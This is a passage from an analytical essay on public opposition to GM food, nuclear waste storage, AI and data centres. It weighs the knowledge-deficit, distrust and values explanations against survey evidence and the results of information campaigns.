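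Data centres also spread benefits and burdens unevenly by place. People anywhere can use the AI that runs in them, while the neighbours live with the building and share a power grid with it. The operator of the grid that serves thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is high. The price rose roughly ninefold in the July 2024 auction. The market's independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the cost. Electricity customers across the region pay that cost, so households there that blame data centres for part of their bills are correct.

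### Separating values from distrust

Persily's remark also supports the distrust explanation, because he said people were judging by the last twenty years of technology. A worker may oppose AI because it will take their job, or because they don't believe the company's promise to retrain them. Even Slovic's dread dimension mixes the two, since people who can't control a hazard have to rely on someone who can. A local board with the power to close a nuclear plant, which Slovic's students valued highly, would give residents both a reason for trust and a share of control.

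Political values can also affect whom people trust. In 2019 the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out that two people who both want the truth can draw different conclusions from the same report if they trust different scientists, so polarisation over climate change does not prove that people are defending their group.

An experiment could separate distrust, interests and principle as reasons for opposing a GM crop. Researchers could describe the same crop to everyone, with the same safety evidence, and vary only whether a seed company or a public body that participants already trusted had developed and checked it. In another version, they could keep the company and vary whether farmers or shoppers gained. The first change should reduce opposition that depends on distrust, and the second should reduce opposition that depends on interests. People who object on principle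 should not change their views much in either case.

Existing surveys provide only limited evidence. Scott and colleagues found that trust in institutions such as seed companies did not predict support for restrictions once they had accounted for perceived risk and disgust. Trust might still matter by lowering perceived risk, which their analysis would hide. They also noted that people oppose GM crops developed by non-profit organisations for poor countries, so dislike of corporations can't be the only reason. Gaskell and colleagues found that Europeans trusted industry and its scientists substantially more in 2005 than in 1999. Over the same period, support for GM food fell in ten of the fifteen countries that had been in the EU throughout.

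## Whether people who know more object less

The deficit model predicts that people who know more will object less. Pollsters have been able to test this since the late 1980s, when researchers in Britain and the United States developed a short true-or-false science quiz. Interviewers in dozens of countries have since used versions of the quiz, alongside questions about what people think of science and particular technologies.

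Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, collected 193 of these surveys from 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They analysed the raw answers instead of averaging published results, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link than studies that find none. They also adjusted for age, sex and education, since graduates might like science for reasons unrelated to their quiz answers.

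On average, people who scored higher were slightly more favourable. The average coefficient was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If 100 people stood in a line from least to most favourable, somebody with an average score would stand in the middle, and somebody who scored better than five people in six would stand about three places further along. Missing surveys are unlikely to explain the link, because the average coefficient fell only to 0.05 when the researchers added 200 imaginary results of zero.

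The link was stronger for some subjects than for others. The figures in the table are sums of the coefficients in the researchers' model.

| Attitude to | General science quiz | Biology and genetics quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

People's scores on the general science quiz were almost unrelated to their views on GM food. Their scores on the biology quiz predicted those views better, which suggests that knowledge of the disputed subject matters more than general knowledge of science. Allum and colleagues wrote that including the biology quiz made the link between knowledge and attitudes about as strong as it was for science in general, but their coefficients add up to only about half that strength.

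The evidence on nuclear power fits the deficit model better. Kahan's American survey also found that concern about nuclear power fell as quiz scores rose, although the quiz tested general science, not knowledge of reactors. Levi and Holder had found that student supporters and opponents of nuclear power knew the same number of facts, but a relationship of 0.12 would be easy to miss in a group of 289 students.

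Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with a 2018 survey of 149,000 people in 144 countries. People with greater scientific literacy thought better of science in every country except Morocco. The overall coefficient was 0.16, close to the 2008 figure of 0.14. The quiz was poor. Of its three questions, one only asked people how well they had understood a definition the interviewer had just read out, and another asked whether they had heard of vaccines. The researchers expect that a better quiz would have shown a stronger relationship. They did not settle whether knowledge improves attitudes, since people who like science may also read more about it.

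This is good evidence about attitudes to science but of limited use to a company with an unpopular product. The interviewers asked whether scientists' work benefits people and whether science will improve life for the next generation, and someone can say yes to both and still oppose a nuclear reactor nearby.

A weak average relationship can also hide well-informed people on both sides. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or strongly against it. Martin and Donovan reported that in the dispute over British identity cards, the groups that understood biometrics best often found the scheme least acceptable. However, a 2017 survey found that the strongest opponents of GM food knew less than people with mild views, the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge mainly made opinions firmer.

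### The strongest opponents of GM food

Philip Fernbach, who teaches marketing at the University of Colorado Boulder, published the survey in 2019 with Nicholas Light and with Scott, Inbar and Rozin, who had earlier studied absolute opposition to GM food. A research company chose the 501 American adults they surveyed to match the population on age, sex, income, education and ethnicity. Participants rated their opposition to GM food and their concern about it from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants then rated how well they understood GM food.

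Finally, they judged fifteen statements, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", on a scale from definitely true to definitely false. Five were about genetics. Each answer earned between −3 and 3 points depending on whether it was right and how sure the person was, so total scores could range from −45 to 45.

Scores fell by 1.35 points for each step up the opposition scale, which ran from 1 to 7, so the strongest opponents scored about 8 points lower than people who did not object at all. A person could score that much lower than someone else by being unsure about three statements that the other person got right with complete confidence. People more strongly opposed also rated their own knowledge higher. Among the strongest opponents, those who scored lower tended to rate their understanding higher, whereas among people with milder views, those who scored higher tended to rate their understanding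 higher.

Opposition was more closely related to how much people thought they knew than to how much they actually knew. The published statistics imply that opposition accounts for about 4% of the variation in quiz scores and 8 or 9% of the variation in self-assessed knowledge.

Even if the whole relationship came from knowledge making people less opposed, the effect would be small. A person who learned enough to gain 10 points on the quiz would move down the opposition scale by about a third of a step. If everybody gained 10 points, the average among Americans in the survey would fall from about 4.5 to roughly 4.2. A fifteen-question quiz measures knowledge crudely, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is, but even a relationship twice as strong would leave most of the opposition in place.

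The researchers had also surveyed about 500 people each in France, Germany and the United States in 2016, using a ten-question genetics quiz and a broader measure of opposition. In all three countries, people who were more opposed rated their own knowledge higher. In the United States they also scored clearly lower on the quiz, but in France and Germany the drop in scores was small enough to be due to chance.

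Fernbach and colleagues checked whether their European samples had been too small by using the 2005 Eurobarometer. Stronger opponents scored lower in that survey, with a correlation of −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany. The square of each correlation, about 3%, is the share of the variation that the two measures have in common. The researchers found a reliable negative relationship in 20 of the 25 countries. They were probably right that the French and German results of 2016 had missed a real but small effect.

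In a further survey in 2018, the researchers asked people to rate their own knowledge before asking about their opposition, in case declaring strong opposition first made people feel obliged to claim that they understood the subject. The results hardly changed. They also held after the researchers accounted for education, and when they asked about gene therapy, which fewer people opposed than GM food.

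The pattern did not appear clearly for climate change. Liberals and moderates who knew less were more likely to doubt that humans cause it, but conservatives who knew less were not. The researchers thought that people's political loyalties could outweigh what they knew, much as Kahan had argued. Views on GM food showed no such political divide, so the deficit model had a good chance of success there.

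Fernbach said in CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* that extreme views often come from people feeling they understand a complex topic better than they do. That is plausible, but a survey that questions people once can't establish it, because someone may decide against GM food first, perhaps because it seems unnatural, then read articles that confirm the decision and feel well informed.

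### Whether the quiz tested the right knowledge

In *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, an article on the campaign site GMWatch, Robinson (2019) reported several objections to the survey. The main one came from Tom Wakeford, who has worked on public engagement with science. He said the quiz treated knowledge as a set of scientific facts and ignored what people understand about the context, such as who told them a fact and what they have experienced themselves. In his view, people who learn many facts about science and few about politics might support GM food because their education has been narrow.

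Wakeford's objection about the quiz is partly right. The researchers asked people how well they understood GM food, then tested them on electrons and DNA, which are different subjects. A farmer who knows a lot about seed contracts and resistant weeds could honestly claim to understand GM crops and still do badly on the quiz. Stronger opponents also scored lower on the genetics statements, but those statements did not cover patents or the rules for approving a crop.

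The researchers anticipated this objection. In the 2018 survey, they asked 537 people for their main reason for opposing GM food or worrying about it, and 73% chose food safety or health. The strongest opponents were more likely to choose it than people with moderate views, and the overall results were the same among only the people who gave that reason. Whether GM food makes people ill is a scientific question, so people who object on that ground can't reply that biology is irrelevant.

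That is a good answer to the claim that opponents are really thinking about something else. It is weaker against the distrust explanation, because someone who suspects that regulators did not test a crop properly would probably also choose food safety from the list, where the nearest alternative was "social/political concerns". Such a person could know that all plants have DNA and still not know whether the regulators had done their job.

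Wakeford's other objection, that online samples are unrepresentative, matters less because face-to-face Eurobarometer interviews showed the same relationship between opposition and quiz scores. Robinson also denied that scientists agree about the safety of GM food, but Pew's survey of scientists showed that most consider it safe.

Robinson's stronger point was that 91% of the people surveyed reported some opposition to GM food. This counts anyone who chose 2 or more on a seven-point scale, so much of the opposition may have been slight. But a figure that high also means that many people who did well on the quiz were at least a little opposed.

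### People who know less about AI

Most people expect the deficit model to hold for AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 301 people online whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and 64% said yes. All 36 senior executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

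The researchers then ran seven studies and found that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. In the most representative study, 1,006 American adults took a 25-question test on how AI works, where people encounter it and what rules apply to it, then said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do tasks such as inventing a recipe, planning a date or telling a funny story. On average, people who answered ten more questions correctly leaned about one point further towards the human on a seven-point scale. People who scored lower were also more likely to agree that AI seemed magical, and the researchers concluded that this explained much of the difference. For tasks that people expect a machine to do, those who knew more were keener to use AI.

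Willingness to use AI is different from approval of it. In another of the studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test. Those who scored lower were slightly more ready to adopt AI products, but also more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. Getting four more answers right was associated with a fall of about 0.16 points in readiness and 0.36 points in fear, both on seven-point scales. The lower fear among people who knew more supports the deficit model, but the difference is small. Because lower scorers were both readier to use AI and more afraid of it, a company cannot count on keen customers to support it in a dispute about regulation.

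*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) also challenges the finding about use. It reanalysed the only one of the seven studies that asked about people's past use of actual AI tools. The link between lower scores and greater use was strong for image generators, health apps and similar tools, mainly in whether people had tried them at all. It was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, which far more people had used. Careless answers could produce the same pattern, since somebody who clicks at random will fail the test and also claim to have used tools that most people have never tried. The survey's only attention check was at the start.

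Other studies suggest that the kind of knowledge people have about AI matters as much as the amount. *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge* (2026) describes an online test of 800 adults in Israel. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reports that people who did well when tested on how AI produces its output or affects society trusted generative AI less. The deficit model predicts the opposite, but someone who has learned that a chatbot can invent a convincing reference has good reason to be wary of its answers.

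Familiarity can also increase both hope and worry. According to *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026), people who were more familiar with AI were more likely to see automated medical decisions as helpful and fair, but also as risky. If a survey asked only whether people were for or against the technology, knowledge might seem to make no difference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that people with experience of a particular application generally had a better opinion of it, but the evidence on AI literacy was mixed.

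Campaigners who warn about AI can cite a survey of specialists to support their own version of the deficit model. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of the 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Its author concluded that advocates should begin by explaining those ideas. But experts who think the danger is remote have little reason to learn the vocabulary of people who study it, so their lack of concern may explain their unfamiliarity. Critics of seed companies could similarly argue that some opponents of GM food never studied genetics because they already opposed the technology.

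### Feeling informed and being informed

Surveys about AI often ask people how much they know instead of testing them, because one question is easier to include than a quiz, but the answers are a poor substitute for test scores. Verí combined three studies in which people both rated their own AI literacy and took a test. Across 2,765 people, the correlation was 0.055, and the data are compatible with no relationship. All three studies came from one research programme, but Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found only weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test among 288 teachers.

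Studies that rely on self-assessed knowledge support only limited conclusions, because some people who call themselves well informed are not. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) found that people's ratings of their own knowledge did not predict whether they would accept the risks of AI in the legal system. Earlier studies of AI had disagreed about whether self-rated knowledge predicts acceptance, and some of that disagreement may come from relying on self-ratings.

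The same problem affects the American figures in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports the latest results of a survey run with Bentley University. The share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Someone who looked only at the latest figures might conclude that Americans are coming to dislike AI as they learn more about it.

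The two trends don't show that, because Gallup gives no breakdown of opinions by knowledge, and the people who changed their minds may not be the ones who felt better informed. Out of every hundred Americans, about six more called themselves knowledgeable in 2026 than in 2024, and eight more took the negative view than in 2025. The national percentages would be the same whether all eight were among the thirty who still said they knew little or among those who had felt well informed all along.

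Something else could also have caused both changes. A person who regularly reads about layoffs and AI may feel more knowledgeable and more pessimistic, even if the articles taught them little about how AI works. Worry could also lead people to learn more, because someone who fears for their job has a reason to read about AI. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly and see whether those who learned more became more negative afterward, or teach a randomly chosen group about AI and compare its views with everyone else's.

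The timing and the age pattern also fit badly with the idea that learning about AI causes dislike of it. Opinion improved from 2023 to 2025, while many Americans were getting used to chatbots. In 2026 self-assessed knowledge was higher in every age group than two years earlier, but opinion had worsened most among adults under 30. In that group the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in one year, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. A change in their job prospects, or in what they had heard about those prospects, could explain this even if their knowledge of AI had not changed.

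The figures don't support the industry's explanation either. If people disliked AI because they felt they did not understand it, the negative share should fall as more people come to feel informed. A defender of the deficit model could reply that these people only think they understand AI. That is a fair reply, since self-ratings have little to do with test scores, but it also means that the survey can't support the model.

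### What each explanation can claim

In the United States and most of Europe, the strongest opponents of GM food know less genetics on average than other people, and a seed company can accurately say so. It would be wrong to say this of opponents in general, because average scores differ by only a few questions and many well-informed people also have doubts. It would also be wrong to infer that the public would accept GM crops if people knew more biology, since the surveys imply at best a small fall in opposition. Nuclear companies can say that people who know more science tend to think slightly better of nuclear power. AI companies can say only that people who know more about AI seem a little less afraid that it will turn on humanity, and those people may also trust its output less.

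These weak relationships don't prove that distrust or values explain the rest. When quiz scores account for 3% of the variation in opposition, the other 97% includes the effects of careless answers, badly worded questions and people who had never thought about the subject before the survey. Researchers who think distrust matters more have to measure it and show that it predicts opposition better than quiz scores do. Values did somewhat better in Kahan's survey, but mainly on climate change, which is far more politically divisive than GM food.

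None of the three explanations predicted that the people most opposed to GM food would feel best informed about it. Supporters of the deficit model can treat this as overconfidence, but it could equally be a result of distrust. Someone who doesn't trust a seed company or its regulators may read a lot by their critics, and so have some reason to feel well informed about GM food without having learned any more basic science, such as facts about electrons.

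## Whether information campaigns change minds

Surveys comparing people who know more with people who know less can't show how opinions change when people are given the facts. Companies have often tried to supply those facts, and in a few cases pollsters measured opinion before and after.

### The Nevada Initiative

In 1987 Congress decided that the United States would study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as a permanent store for its spent nuclear fuel. Nevada has no nuclear power station, and its government fought the plan. The opposition baffled officials at the Energy Department and people in the nuclear industry, and many of them put it down to "irrationality and ignorance", according to Slovic, Layman and Flynn in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*.

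In 1991 the American Nuclear Energy Council, a trade body, set out to change Nevadans' minds. The Reno Gazette-Journal's *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project* (1991) reported that the council planned to spend $8.7 million on advertising in the state over three years, about $7 per resident. Its consultants' confidential proposal said the advertisements would drive hostile Nevadans into "the undecided camp, where they will be more receptive to factual information". A utility executive leaked the proposal, and *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (1991), in the campaigners' newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, printed that passage.

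*Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995) describes the advertisements. In one, a train rammed a truck at high speed to show that the cask of waste on board would survive. In others, Energy Department scientists explained that the waste could not explode. A popular former sportscaster narrated them.

Many Nevadans had objections that a film of a crash test does not address. Flynn, Mertz and Slovic (1991) interviewed 500 people that spring, before the advertisements began, for *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey*. Ninety per cent thought residents should have the final say on the site, and 73% wanted the state to keep fighting it even if that meant giving up benefits. Twenty-eight of the people interviewed around Las Vegas came from households where somebody had worked for the Energy Department or its contractors, and 16 of them would have voted against the site.

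The table shows how Nevadans said they would vote on the site. The figures come from Flynn and colleagues, the Reno Gazette-Journal, the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994) and the Las Vegas Sun's *Survey*. The 1990 poll used slightly different wording.

| Poll | Against (%) | For (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 69 | 14 |
| Autumn 1990 | 77 | 12 |
| March–April 1991 | 80 | 15 |
| October–November 1991, while the advertisements ran | 74 | 19 |
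| Reported May 1994 | 69 | no data |
| October 2004 | 77 | 19 |

Opposition was six points lower during the campaign than before it. With about 500 people in each poll, chance could produce a gap of around five points, so a small part of the fall may be real. But opposition had risen 11 points in the two years before the campaign, and by 2004 it was back at 77%. Other things evidently moved opinion at least as much as the advertisements did.

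In Decision Research's autumn 1991 poll, 72% of Nevadans said they had seen the advertisements. Of those, 32% said the advertisements had made them less supportive of the Yucca Mountain site, and fewer than 15% said more supportive. Nearly half did not believe the advertisements. Total opposition did not rise, so a third of viewers can't have turned against the site. Most of these people had probably opposed it already and were calling themselves "less supportive" to complain about the advertising. The industry blamed bad information. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Yucca Mountain Site Heats Up*, a utility executive said Nevadans were acting on "very one-sided information".

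Mushkatel and Pijawka (*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions*, 1992) interviewed 701 people in and around Las Vegas the following summer. Of those who had seen the advertisements, only 3.3% said they now trusted the government more to build the store, while almost 41% trusted it less and 60% said their trust had not changed. Those figures add up to 104%, so at least one is wrong. A magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain during the survey, and 428 of the interviews took place after it.

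The survey's most useful question was about who supplies the information. Of the respondents, 46% said they would be likely to change their view if a neutral source reported that the risks were smaller than they believed. Only 33% said the same about risk information from the Energy Department. People predict their own reactions badly, but these answers fit the distrust explanation. They also mean that nearly half of a very hostile population thought facts could change their minds.

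The leak further damaged the campaign. The council's vice-president had testified that the advertising was strictly "to inform and educate the public", but the leaked documents described plans to hire local reporters to present the industry's side to their colleagues. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys then parodied each advertisement as it appeared, using a narrator called Ron Ditto, and a restaurant advertised a tomato that had survived a collision with a train.

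Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada Initiative*, concluded that the campaign's managers had misunderstood the dispute, that their attempt at covert manipulation had been exposed, and above all that they lacked the trust they needed to talk credibly about risk. All three had also surveyed Nevadans for the state agency contesting the site. The polls are consistent with their conclusions but don't prove them, because no trusted sponsor ran the same advertisements for comparison.

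By 2002, supporters of the Yucca Mountain site were addressing people outside Nevada. The Las Vegas Sun described an advertisement in Delaware that showed sailboats and asked readers whether nuclear waste should stay beside their own river or go to a distant desert. The advertisement appealed openly to readers' interests and taught them nothing about casks. The Senate approved the site that July over Nevada's objection, but the Obama administration later stopped the project.

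### Monsanto's summer of 1998

Monsanto spent far less per person in Britain, where its £1 million of newspaper advertisements in the summer of 1998 came to under two pence per resident. One headline read "Food biotechnology is a matter of opinions," according to Reuters Events, and the company said it wanted to encourage a debate. Monbiot (1998), in *counter spun*, called this "Machiavellian subterfuge".

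In November 1998 Greenpeace obtained private polling by Greenberg Research for Monsanto. According to BioWorld, the share of Britons who found GM food unacceptable had risen from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998. FWi's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the earlier figure as 35%. With either starting figure, the share rose by at least 13 percentage points in the year of the campaign.

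This does not show that the campaign backfired. BioWorld also reports that negative views of the term "genetic modification" had already risen from 36% to 44% by May 1998, before the advertisements appeared, and reached 50% in September. They rose by a little over one point a month before the campaign and one and a half points a month afterwards, a difference too small to attribute to the advertising. Moreover, in August the scientist Arpad Pusztai had said on television that GM potatoes stunted the growth of rats.

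Monsanto's advertisements may have worked on their intended readers. The company aimed them at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*, and pollsters found growing support in that group and among members of parliament. But nobody compared people who had seen the advertisements with similar people who hadn't.

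According to the leaked memo, telling people in earlier focus groups that British food safety agencies had approved a GM seed had reduced support for it. The statement was true, and Monsanto presumably expected it to reassure people. Like the insiders in the PABE study, the pollsters blamed the BSE crisis for the loss of faith in regulators.

Supermarkets were angry too. One manager told the pollsters that Monsanto had "foisted" GM ingredients on the shops without preparing customers for them. In 1999 most of the large British chains removed those ingredients from their own-brand food.

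### "GM Nation?"

The British government tried a public debate on GM crops instead of advertisements. "GM Nation?" ran for about six weeks from June 2003 under an independent board, with a budget of roughly £500,000. A column in ColdType complained at the launch that ministers had set aside nothing for advertising and planned discussions in only six towns. Local groups then organised hundreds more meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in the UK.

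The participants were volunteers, and they were much more hostile to GM food than the general public. When independent evaluators surveyed a representative sample that summer, a little over a third opposed GM food, and about as many were neither for nor against it.

The board had foreseen this problem, so it also recruited 77 people who had no involvement in the dispute and put them in ten groups, each of which met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, they read official material, looked for their own and kept diaries. By the second meeting they were more worried about the risks of GM crops and more suspicious of the companies and the government, but also more willing to see benefits for medicine and poor countries. The board concluded that attitudes hardened as people engaged with the subject.

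The deficit model predicts the opposite. But the groups included only 77 people, and the board had no comparison group that met twice without doing any reading, so newspaper coverage could have caused the change. People who search freely also tend to find more criticism than praise. Stephen Palacios, a marketing consultant who spoke at the National Research Council's 2015 workshop, found that a quick web search produced more sites against GM organisms than for them. The groups are fairly good evidence of what happens when people look into a technology during a public row, but weak evidence of what a neutral course of lessons would do.

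### Lessons, leaflets and labels

In 2019, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues tested a neutral lesson on the science behind GM food in a five-week experiment with 231 American undergraduates. Students who learned the science became more positive about GM food, saw it as less risky and were more willing to eat it. This is the best evidence that teaching biology can improve attitudes to GM food, but students are used to accepting what they learn in a course, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the change lasted beyond the five weeks.

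An older experiment was closer to what companies do. Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer (2003) tested material about GM products, ranging from balanced information to ordinary advertising, on 1,655 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK. None of it improved attitudes, and people who received any of it were less likely to choose the GM product than people who received none. Scholderer and Frewer thought the material had reminded people of doubts they already had.

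Telling people that scientists agree works a little better. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on contested subjects, including climate change and GM food. Telling people about the consensus raised their estimates of how far scientists agree by about half a standard deviation, but moved their own beliefs by only 0.12 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who had read the message would believe the scientific position more strongly than about 55 of every 100 people who hadn't. The effect is real and takes little effort to produce, but it would settle few disputes.

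The largest change in attitudes to GM food came from mandatory labels, which taught people almost nothing. From July 2016, Vermont required foods produced with genetic engineering to say so on the label. Seed and food companies had long warned that such labels would frighten shoppers. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) used more than 7,800 survey responses from 2014 to 2017 to compare opposition to GM food in Vermont with opposition in the rest of the country. They subtracted the national change from Vermont's to remove nationwide trends, and estimated that the labels had reduced opposition by 19%.

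The estimate has weaknesses. Vermonters answered by telephone and other Americans online, and only one state had labels to study. Congress also overrode the law within a month, although some companies kept labelling. Even so, the companies' prediction of a scare looks wrong. Labels let shoppers avoid GM food, and people may worry less about something they can refuse. Vermonters may also have relaxed after seeing the labels on foods they had eaten for years.

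### Telling people about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

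This partly supports Jensen Huang and other executives who complain about doomers, since alarming messages do alarm people. It also suggests that silencing the doomers would not change people's larger worries.

Forecasts seem to change opinions about policy even less. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in 2024 and told some of them that AI would transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people somewhat more anxious about jobs but barely affected their support for retraining schemes or a basic income. This is discouraging for campaigners who expect people to demand action once they know what is coming. But a single short text is a weak test of that expectation, because the public has heard such forecasts for years.

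Both experiments recorded what people thought just after reading, so they can't show whether the worry lasted until the following week, or whether the effect of a company's good news would have lasted longer.

### Why a lesson can work when a campaign fails

The students in the GM food experiment had no reason to suspect their teachers of having a commercial interest in GM food. In the Las Vegas survey, Mushkatel and Pijawka asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they trusted information about the waste store from different sources. University scientists averaged 6.4 and utility industry scientists 4.7, although a scientist from either group might have given the same account of the casks. As Slovic argued, trust is also easier to lose than to build, so a seller who is caught manipulating people starts the next campaign with less trust.

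Unlike teachers, advertisers also have to share their audience with opponents, journalists and, in Las Vegas, disc jockeys. Dietram Scheufele told the National Research Council workshop that scientists wrongly imagine they have "some form of communication monopoly" on new technologies. An advertiser can win more of the audience's attention by spending more, but the effect may not last. In Texas in 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded a governor's campaign to let them randomly choose when and where about $2 million of its advertising ran. Support for the governor rose sharply while the advertisements were on air, but the gain had almost disappeared within about a week.

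Some objections cannot be answered with facts. Nevadans wanted the final say, which the industry's television advertisements could not give them. The Vermont labels gave shoppers a little control, and opposition fell.

Distance from the project also matters. In January 2013 researchers went door to door in Key West, Florida, explaining a plan to release genetically engineered mosquitoes against dengue fever. Of the residents who listened, 60% were in favour and 23% opposed, according to the National Research Council summary. In November 2016 about 58% of voters in the surrounding county backed a trial, close to the share in the doorstep interviews. In Key Haven, the suburb where the company planned to release the insects, about 65% voted against it.

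Sponsors often ask questions in ways that make their results look better. *Building Confidence in Americas Nuclear Future* (2026), from the public relations firm Ruder Finn, reports that 66% of people were more supportive of nuclear power after learning that it was affordable and cut emissions. The firm concludes that "Facts move opinion", but people who have just read a list of benefits know which answer the sponsor wants. The Nevada polls had the same flaw in the opposite direction, because they also asked people to report how their own views had changed.

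Bisconti Research's *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective* describes a better method. Pollsters questioned the same people before and after a period of advertising, then showed them pictures of the advertisements to see who recalled them. They subtracted the change in answers among people who did not recall the advertisements from the change among people who did. This removes the effect of news that everyone heard. It doesn't account for the possibility that people who already like nuclear power are more open to its advertisements and remember them better.

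### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, most of which would restrict construction. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Technology executives had paid for a year of advertising and political committees before the vote.

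The advertising may have changed minds even where the industry lost the vote. Suppose 65% of a town opposed a data centre in the spring and advertising reduced that to 55% by November. The industry would have persuaded one resident in ten, a very good result for any campaign, and still have lost. Without a poll from before the advertising, or a similar town that saw none, nobody can tell this case from one in which opposition was 55% all along.

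The places that voted were also unusual, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and towns that welcomed a data centre had little reason to hold a vote. Companies may have spent most where they expected to lose, which would make advertising look harmful to their cause even if it helped. Some of the industry's money went to friendly candidates rather than to local measures. A resident can also accept all the advertisements' claims about jobs and tax revenue, use AI every day, and still vote against a data centre because they want it built in another county.

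## Whether distrust causes opposition or follows from it

Many Nevadans who opposed the Yucca Mountain site also distrusted the Energy Department. Their distrust may have led them to oppose the site. Or they may have opposed it for other reasons, such as not wanting the waste nearby, and then come to distrust the officials who kept promoting it. A one-time poll would show the same pattern either way.

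Researchers have studied the link between distrust and opposition in both directions. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a Chinese study of GM food, treats trust as a cause. Most people know little about GM food and have to rely on companies, regulators and scientists to judge it, so people who trust these institutions see more benefit and less risk. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, from 2025, treats trust as the result. People who accepted the storage sites were more likely to trust the authorities' information about them, and the odds of trusting it were about a fifth as high among people who worried that radiation would cause genetic harm.

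### Two models

In the causal-chain model, trust shapes how risky and how useful people think a technology is, and those judgements determine whether they accept it. For example, if residents learn that a regulator hid a leak, they trust the regulator less, then come to see the reactor as more dangerous, and then oppose it.

In the associationist model, people have a general liking or dislike for a technology, perhaps because of their values or what their friends think, and this feeling influences every answer they give about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will call it dangerous and unnecessary and its managers dishonest, though none of these opinions caused the others. Psychologists call this reliance on an overall feeling the affect heuristic.

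If distrust causes opposition, as the causal chain model holds, a regulator that behaves better should reduce opposition. Under the associationist model, better behaviour will win little trust from people who already dislike the technology.

Researchers try to tell the models apart by checking whether trust and acceptance still correlate after allowing for general attitude. Suppose, for illustration, that trust in regulators and acceptance of GM food correlate at 0.5, and that each correlates at 0.7 with general attitude, which a pollster might measure by asking whether GM food is a good or a bad thing. If attitude alone produced both answers, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is almost exactly 0.5. The correlation left after allowing for attitude is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02, where dividing by 0.51 (1 − 0.49) corrects for the variation that attitude already explains.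 Among people who like GM food equally, those who trust regulators more would then be hardly any more likely to accept it.

If trust and acceptance correlate with each other at 0.5 but with attitude at only 0.4, the correlation between them after controlling for attitude is (0.5 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.40. Trust would then have a substantial link to acceptance that attitude doesn't explain.

But the remainder of 0.02 in the first example doesn't prove that attitude came first. The correlations would be the same if trust shaped people's general attitude and that attitude then decided whether they accepted GM food. The calculation also depends on measuring attitude separately from acceptance. "Is GM food a good thing?" and "Is GM food acceptable?" are nearly the same question, so controlling for the answer to one leaves little in the other for anything else to explain.

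### Surveys of GM food

In *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies*, Eiser, Miles and Frewer (2002) used survey data to argue for the associationist model, in which people's trust and their judgements of risk both express a more general attitude.

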